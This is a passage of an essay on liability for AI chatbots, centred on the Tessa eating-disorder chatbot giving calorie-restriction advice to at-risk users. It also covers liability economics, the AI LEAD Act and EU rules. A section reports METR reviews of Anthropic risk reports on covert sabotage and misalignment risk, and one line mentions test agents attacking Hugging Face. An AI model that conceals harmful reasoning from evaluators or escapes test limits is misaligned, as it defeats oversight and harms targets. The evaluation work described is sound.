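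Character.AI's notices had a similar weakness. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, and in October 2024 the company announced a revised notice to remind users that the AI was not a real person. But some characters insisted they were real people, so a teenager could see the notice and still be told the opposite by a character he had been talking to for months.

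Notices like these can also count against the company. If it reminds users that its characters are not people, it evidently knows that some might forget. A party that warned about a danger will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, so the third claim in the table tends to undermine the fourth. The *Garcia* case settled before anyone decided whether Character.AI's notices were adequate.

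American law gives less weight to warnings than it once did. An official comment on section 402A allowed sellers to assume that people would read a warning and obey it. Under the Restatement (Third), a warning does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This is a serious problem for Cass, because Tessa already had a safer design before the upgrade.

The European directive takes a similar position. Under recital 31, a warning is not "sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Warnings still have some relevance because courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product. But Article 7(2)(h) also requires courts to consider the specific needs of the intended users, and recital 31 extends foreseeable use to predictable misuse, such as lapses in concentration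 or the behaviour of children. A careful vendor should expect that some people at risk of an eating disorder want permission to eat less, and that they will remember the calorie figure and ignore the disclaimer.

A warning deserves the most weight when it describes a limit that no reasonable design could remove and gives the user a way to deal with it. "This chatbot may not recognise an emergency", followed by a crisis line number, would meet both conditions. That warning could help NEDA if Tessa missed an emergency, but it would not help against a complaint about the calorie advice.

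### What a simple design makes foreseeable

A designer who limits what a system can do also limits what can go wrong with it, and this is the most defensible reason to count simplicity in the designer's favour. Someone writing a fixed script should consider how each line might hurt a reader and how the program might send it at the wrong moment, but need not consider sentences the program cannot write. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that her team knew "A.I. isn't ready for this population" and so wrote all the responses in advance. Blaming the researchers for the calorie target would mean blaming them for a capability they deliberately left out.

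A simple system's remaining dangers are also harder to excuse. If the snack advice was among Tessa's prewritten replies, anyone who understood eating disorders and read them all could have found it before Ostroff did. Rauws's explanation therefore implies that the generative feature was not at fault, but also that nobody had properly checked the text Tessa was sending, which is a more basic failure.

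The harm from generated answers was foreseeable for a different reason. The researchers had avoided generative AI because they thought it unsafe for these users. Cass had worked with them on the trial and could at least have asked why they wanted only prewritten replies.

Angela Celio Doyle of Equip, an online treatment programme for eating disorders, told Yahoo Life that society values thinness above health, so AI that draws on what society has written will pick up advice that harms people with eating disorders. She said this after the event, so it does not prove what Cass knew in 2022, but nobody needed to understand the model's inner workings to reach the same conclusion.

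### "We never meant it to replace people"

Thompson said in June 2023 that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the human connection of the helpline. That was a statement about NEDA's intentions, but how people would use Tessa also depended on what else was available. Yahoo Life reported that closing the helpline would leave visitors to NEDA's website with either a database of resources or Tessa. A visitor who wanted a reply would therefore have only Tessa.

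NEDA also had reason to expect visitors who were already ill. The psychologist Alexis Conason told Yahoo Life that people often come to NEDA's website when they are just beginning to think about change. She said a chatbot that in effect tells them they can keep restricting food and focusing on weight loss gives them "the green light". Under the European directive, a court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as its intended users. Calling Tessa a prevention tool would therefore not exclude people with eating disorders from the court's consideration, because an eating-disorder charity predictably attracts them.

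The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives more weight to the maker's stated purpose. By statute, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products largely alone. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced the 2019 guidance in force when Tessa was online, includes claims to boost self-esteem, encourage healthy eating and help with weight-loss goals among wellness claims. It excludes claims to treat an eating disorder such as anorexia.

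Tessa falls between these categories. Its lessons on body image resemble a self-esteem product, but its purpose was to prevent an illness. The guidance does allow claims that healthy choices may reduce the risk of certain chronic diseases, such as heart disease and type 2 diabetes, if the link is generally accepted. The dieting advice looks more like a typical wellness product than the original course did, so a regulator who considered only the subject matter might have worried less about Tessa after it began recommending weight loss.

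The FDA's test for low risk doesn't fit chatbots well either. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that could be unsafe without specific controls. The guidance's examples of products that fail, such as sunlamps, lasers and devices that stimulate the nervous system, all pose physical hazards. A chatbot that gives calorie limits to people at risk of anorexia might fail on the third criterion, but the guidance does not address such a case.

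The software's sophistication does not decide either question. The FDA states that inclusion in its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe, so a vendor could not use that status to prove that its chatbot was harmless.

### When a limit protects users and when it endangers them

There is a good argument for giving some credit for low capability. A scripted chatbot was the cautious choice for people at risk of eating disorders. If the law treated it no better than a chatbot that could say anything, charities would have less reason to choose it. Many people with these illnesses never get treatment, so a limited tool may be better than none. An organisation that is honest about what its tool cannot do deserves more sympathy than one that oversells it.

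Offering a system to vulnerable people can be more careless when the organisation knows about the system's limits. The European directive's preamble gives the smoke alarm as an example of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. If an alarm misses ordinary kitchen fires, the simplicity of its circuit is no excuse, because people rely on it while they sleep.

Gizmodo notes that the researchers had identified Tessa's trouble with unexpected messages as its biggest problem. A charity that offered such a chatbot to people likely to write "I want to be thin so badly" needed to give them an easy way to reach a person when it failed, as the helpline had done. Tessa's simplicity therefore weakened the case for moving people to it from the helpline.

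These two arguments are compatible if the credit goes to whoever imposed a limit and kept it in place. Tessa's stock reply protected users from improvised diet advice, so it counts in the researchers' favour, but not in Cass's if Cass removed the reply. NEDA deserves credit only if it took reasonable steps to make sure the limit was still there.

The credit should also cover only harms that the limit prevented. In the "Don't eat" exchange, the danger came from the program's inability to understand the user.

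### Checking the claim for the version in use

According to Thompson, Tessa would say "I don't understand you" when it had no suitable reply. Asking it a few questions about calories would have been an easy way to check whether it still did, and so whether it was still a closed system.

A party that argues it was not at fault because the system had low capability should normally have checked the version in use in this way. Its defence is that it reasonably thought the system was harmless, which is hard to accept when another company could change the system at any time and nobody checked it. For a small charity, a written assurance from the vendor might be enough at first, but not after someone reported a reply that the charity's own experts had not written.

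If a chatbot could not have produced the harmful words, it did not cause the harm, even if nobody had checked beforehand. It would be unfair to make NEDA pay for an injury that Tessa could not have caused just because NEDA had never tested the chatbot.

American consumer law already requires companies to have evidence for what they say their AI can do. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced several cases over deceptive uses of AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found it 53% accurate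 on general-purpose writing.

Those companies exaggerated what their products could do and NEDA understated what Tessa could do, but people can rely on either kind of statement. A parent who hears that a chatbot "can't go off script" might let a teenager use it alone. It would make sense to require evidence for that claim too. The FTC generally has no power over genuine charities, so it could more easily enforce such a requirement against a company like Cass. A vendor that advertises its chatbot as intelligent should also expect scepticism if it later defends the chatbot as a simple program.

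### A capability claim that can expire

Developers also say that much more powerful systems have limited capabilities. Several reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, show how long such a claim can last. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from the AI company Anthropic and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be engaging in harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests had missed, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's "limited capabilities".

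Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about newer models in its discussion of misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

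In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

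Evidence that a system has low capability is also becoming harder to obtain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. By August, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the results to show that they lack the ability. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

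In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold at the time. The August report's account of the models' limits may therefore already have been out of date when readers relied on it.

Tessa was never dangerous on this scale. Its capabilities changed because a vendor added a feature, whereas Anthropic's models become more capable mainly through training. But in both cases the claim is about a particular version at a particular time. Anyone who relies on such a claim should specify the version, what change would make the claim false, and which safeguards would then take over. Anthropic at least published its argument, listed ways it could be wrong, and let critics examine it. If Rauws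 is right about the upgrade, NEDA's claim had been false since 2022, and Thompson was still making it after Tessa went offline.

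## Which liability rule would work best for jointly built systems?

A vendor that could lose money by skipping a safety check has a reason to carry it out. Economists therefore judge a liability rule both by whether it compensates injured people and by how it affects what organisations do before anyone gets hurt. Designing a good rule is harder for a system like Tessa, because a rule that makes one organisation careful can give the others a reason to be less careful.

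### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That often means holding liable whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million injury, so the expected harm is $100,000. Any one of three precautions would prevent the injury. The vendor could spend $10,000 announcing every change to the software, which would work because the nonprofit would reject any dangerous change it knew about. The researchers could spend $25,000 reviewing the chatbot, or the nonprofit could spend $30,000 testing it.

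Making only the vendor liable is the cheapest rule, because the vendor will spend $10,000 to prevent the injury and avoid an expected bill of $100,000. The researchers would spend $25,000 to prevent it if only they were liable, and the nonprofit would spend $30,000 if only it were liable.

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will find the cheapest solution, whoever the law makes pay. For example, a liable nonprofit could pay the vendor $10,000 for notice instead of spending $30,000 on tests. Such a bargain is plausible between two companies with a detailed contract, but less so for NEDA, which paid nothing for Tessa and says nobody consulted it about the upgrade.

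Courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that a court could instead ask the easier question of who was best placed to compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act. When the danger comes from a software update, the vendor is usually best placed to do both.

### Strict liability or negligence

The vendor in the example would give notice of an update under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts treated silence as careless. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the two rules can encourage the same care but lead people to undertake different amounts of a risky activity. Strict liability makes a careful vendor pay for the injuries that happen anyway. Negligence does not, so the vendor can ignore those injuries when deciding how many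 chatbots to supply.

Say a careful vendor earns $3,000 from each charity it serves, and its chatbot still causes an average of $4,000 of harm at each one. Under negligence, the vendor would not be liable for that harm and would keep operating. Under strict liability, it would lose $1,000 per charity and stop, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if each charity's users get $20,000 worth of free help, stopping leaves people worse off overall. A prevention service like Tessa could easily be in this position, because the people it helps do not pay for it. A grant towards the vendor's insurance could keep such a service running.

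Strict liability can also give potential victims less reason to protect themselves. This objection is weak for a chatbot like Tessa, because a person at risk of an eating disorder can do little to guard against bad advice from a charity's website. A more practical problem with negligence is that the victim would have to prove the vendor was careless, and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

### When several parties share the loss

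If all three parties in the example are strictly liable and split the loss equally, each expects to pay about $33,333. Each precaution costs less than that, so each party would act if it thought nobody else would. But the vendor might save its $10,000 in the hope that the nonprofit is testing, while the nonprofit might skip testing in the hope that the researchers are reviewing. The parties could pay for only the most expensive precaution, for all three at a total of $65,000, or for none.

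Unequal shares can also fail to prevent an injury, even if they seem fair afterward. If the vendor expects a jury to assign it only 5% of the responsibility, it expects to pay $5,000 and will not spend $10,000 on notice.

The economist Bengt Holmström identified the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for people who share the proceeds of joint work. The same mathematics applies to a shared loss. If the nonprofit could reduce the expected harm by $2,000 by spending another $1,000 on testing, the testing would be worthwhile. But a nonprofit that bears 30% of the loss would save only $600, so it wouldn't pay for the testing.

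To have the right incentive, each party must bear all the extra harm its carelessness causes. Holmström proved that when people can vary their effort smoothly, no way of dividing a total exactly among them gives everyone that incentive. If the loss were $1 million, three parties could each pay the full amount, with the extra $2 million going to the state, but a court would struggle to justify collecting three times the loss. The parties would also have a strong reason to hide injuries.

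Negligence partly avoids this problem, because a party that took reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the researchers have left and the injury can be prevented only if the vendor announces its updates and the nonprofit tests them. Together these precautions cost $40,000, still well below the expected harm.

- If only the vendor is strictly liable, the nonprofit has no reason to test. The vendor could pay for the tests as well and still come out ahead, but only if it can make sure that somebody carries them out properly.
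- If the two are strictly liable for half each, both will act if each trusts the other. But if either expects the other to do nothing, its own precaution is a waste of money, so both may do nothing.
- Under negligence, the vendor can free itself from liability by spending $10,000, whatever the nonprofit does. The nonprofit would then face the whole $100,000 alone, so it will spend $30,000 on testing.

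A negligence rule works best when two parties must both act to prevent an injury. For it to work, however, courts must recognise that each party has a duty and find out afterwards whether each performed it.

### When the vendor cannot pay

Liability does little to deter a company with few assets. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. If the vendor in the original example has only $50,000, a $1 million judgment will cost it no more than that. Its expected payment is 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, so it saves money by not giving notice. Notice would be worth the cost only if the vendor had more than $100,000 in assets.

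The researchers' university can probably pay damages, so their $25,000 review is the cheapest precaution that liability can directly encourage. But a court that held the university liable would be relying on a review that the researchers may have no right to carry out. In Tessa's case, Cass controlled the software by then.

It may be better to make the nonprofit pay whenever the vendor can't. The nonprofit would then have a reason to buy notice from the vendor for $10,000, or to choose a vendor with enough money or insurance. This works only if the nonprofit learns about the vendor's finances before the injury, and a small charity might not think to ask.

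### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party answers for all | Usually the vendor | That the system was defective and injured her | The vendor goes bankrupt, or the others stop checking |
| Everyone in the chain is jointly liable | Whichever party has money, which then seeks contribution | That the system injured her and that each defendant helped to supply it | A minor contributor pays most of the bill, or refuses to take part in such projects |
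| Liability follows control of each layer | Whoever controlled the part that failed | Which part failed and who controlled it | The cause is hard to trace, or lies in a combination of parts |
| Pooled fund | All companies that pay into it | That the system injured her | A careless company pays little more than a careful one |
| Compulsory insurance | The liable party's insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | Insurers refuse cover or cannot judge the risk |

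In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant alone is liable for an accident, even if a supplier caused it, and must carry insurance. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. This rule suits a plant whose operator controls what happens on the site. It would probably suit a chatbot vendor less well, because the vendor has less control over which patients a hospital sends to its chatbot.

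American law on toxic waste sites is closer to joint liability for the whole chain. The government can often recover the full cost of a clean-up from a single company that contributed to the pollution, and that company can then seek repayment from the others. Polluted sites get cleaned up this way, but the companies have spent years suing one another. An academic team would have good reason to avoid a chatbot project if a small part in it could make the university pay for all the harm.

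Hilbert, who traces every output of an AI system to human choices, favours liability that follows control. He thinks each party's share should depend on how specific its intentions were and how far it could foresee the harm. Cass would then bear most of the liability for Tessa's calorie advice. Hilbert acknowledges that this approach leaves open "who owes what share when many hands build one system", and that fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model.

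Reed and colleagues make a similar proposal for regulation rather than damages. They argue that placing the whole burden on one party makes it answer for matters it could neither know about nor control. But they would still hold the organisation that deploys the system mainly responsible. They would add suppliers to hold more parties responsible, so a deployer could not use the suppliers' responsibility as an excuse.

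A pooled fund can compensate victims without requiring them to find out what went wrong. The United States compensates vaccine injuries this way, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Hilbert mentions vaccine policy as one model for reforming AI liability, along with environmental and financial regulation. But equal contributions give vendors little incentive to be careful. If 100 vendors contribute equally, one vendor's failure to announce updates adds $100,000 to the fund's expected costs but only $1,000 to that vendor's own contribution. The fund would have to charge careless vendors more, which would require inspecting them.

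Compulsory insurance deals more directly with a vendor that cannot pay. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 million would charge the vendor about $100,000 more for not announcing its updates, so the vendor would announce them, provided the insurer could check. But American insurers have recently introduced exclusions for generative AI, so a vendor might not find cover at any reasonable price, and a legal requirement to carry it would then keep that vendor off the market.

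The best arrangement for a system like Tessa is probably strict liability for the vendor, backed by compulsory insurance, and negligence liability for the nonprofit and the researchers. The vendor can usually take the cheapest precaution, and insurance gives even a vendor with little money a reason to take it. Negligence liability keeps the nonprofit responsible for checks that the vendor cannot do well, such as comparing replies with clinical guidelines. If insurers will not provide the cover, making the nonprofit pay when the vendor can't is a reasonable substitute, though it is hard on small charities.

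### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes fairly close to this combination. It would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue developers in federal court. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about what the system would do. They would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

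The bill's definitions are broad. AI includes "symbolic" and "static" methods, so the scripted version of Tessa would probably count. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system for their own use or someone else's. Cass would clearly qualify, and so might the researchers, because the bill has no exemption for universities. The bill also counts unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in a system as part of its design, which makes it hard for developers to blame the model.

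A claimant would have to show that one of these failings more likely than not caused her injury. If she alleged a defective design, she would normally also have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". In some cases a court could infer a defect from the kind of incident, without proof of exactly what was wrong.

A deployer would normally be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the deployer would owe everything the developer would have owed, and could then try to recover the money. A court would have to dismiss a deployer that had not modified or misused the system if the developer was a party to the case, was within the court's jurisdiction and could pay.

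In the Tessa case, Cass would therefore pay for harm caused by the calorie advice, and NEDA would pay only if Cass couldn't. NEDA would also have some protection in its contract, because the bill forbids developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in agreements with deployers. The researchers would probably not be strictly liable, because a developer is not liable for harm caused solely by a later change that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

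In the original prevention example, these rules produce the cheapest result when the vendor is solvent, and they give the nonprofit a reason to check the vendor's solvency. They work less well when notice and testing are both necessary. A nonprofit with a solvent vendor could skip its tests without becoming liable under the bill, because failing to test is neither a modification nor a misuse. A negligence claim under state law might survive, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

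Some of the drafting is also unclear. Under the bill, a developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm may each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss, so a court would have to decide whether each is liable for the whole loss or only for its own portion. The insolvency rule also refers to "the developer" as though a system had only one. If Cass were bankrupt but the researchers' university were not, the bill does not make clear whether NEDA would have to pay Cass's share.

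Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as sponsors in March 2026, but the bill had received no roll-call vote by late August, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

Other American proposals are narrower or less developed. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

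*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and former White House AI adviser, David Sacks, think current liability law would work better than new rules. Their position leaves open whether developers or deployers should pay. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who owes damages for an AI agent's actions or how careful its developer has to be.

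### The American Law Institute's project

American judges may get help from the American Law Institute, whose Restatements they already use in product liability cases. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project, begun in 2024, to write principles for AI cases. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the project with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, said there were too few court decisions for a Restatement. He listed the division of responsibility along the supply chain among the hard questions.

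The project was still in development in May 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), and advisers met to discuss a draft on 26 June. The project aims to adapt existing law to AI and will not bind any court. It covers bodily injury and property damage, so it may offer little to a user if a chatbot caused them distress but no physical illness. The AI LEAD Act would also cover some psychological harm.

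Articles that the American Law Institute has summarised alongside the project dispute a common argument for strict liability. According to that argument, victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect inside an opaque AI system, so companies that sell such systems should pay for all the injuries the systems cause and insure against the cost. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that this ignores how much expanding liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. A victim's health insurer can often pay a hospital bill without a lawsuit, whereas liability insurance usually has to cover lawyers' fees too. But health insurance alone gives the vendor no reason to announce its updates.

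*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for claims over the development and release of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Negligence seems right for an upstream developer that cannot foresee every use of its model. The argument is less persuasive for a vendor that sells a finished chatbot for a particular group of patients, because the vendor knows who will use the chatbot and can test it on the questions they are likely to ask.

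### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims for harm caused by AI systems. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. The proposal would not have created strict liability, and claimants would still have relied on national law.

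The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and members of the European Parliament argued about that decision in a debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

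Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI companies the same way. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers AI development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and that Europe needs to lead in building AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, had also said earlier that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

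The case for relying on existing law is stronger than the phone charger comparison implies. The Product Liability Directive already treats software like other products, eases the burden of proof and lets a victim claim the whole loss from any liable manufacturer. It places the cost on the vendor, which can usually take the cheapest precaution. The AI Act adds duties to prevent harm, but the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. Another law could add legal costs before anyone knows how well these two work.

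But existing law leaves some claims uncovered. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The Product Liability Directive would not help a user trying to show that a charity had carelessly ignored a complaint about its chatbot. It also would not help a company, such as Hugging Face, that was attacked by agents still in testing.

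The withdrawn directive could have helped the user in the charity case, but only after the user proved that the charity was careless. Its presumption would then have made it easier to link that carelessness to the chatbot's reply. It would have helped less with a test that escaped its limits, because Hugging Face would still have had to show the developer was at fault. Van Sparrentak's proposal would cover such a test, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

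A new European law would therefore be most useful if it dealt with careless deployers and unreleased systems, and left injuries from finished products to the directive that already covers them. The Commission could reasonably wait for the first judgments under that directive before changing it, but those judgments will not show how to treat claims the directive excludes.
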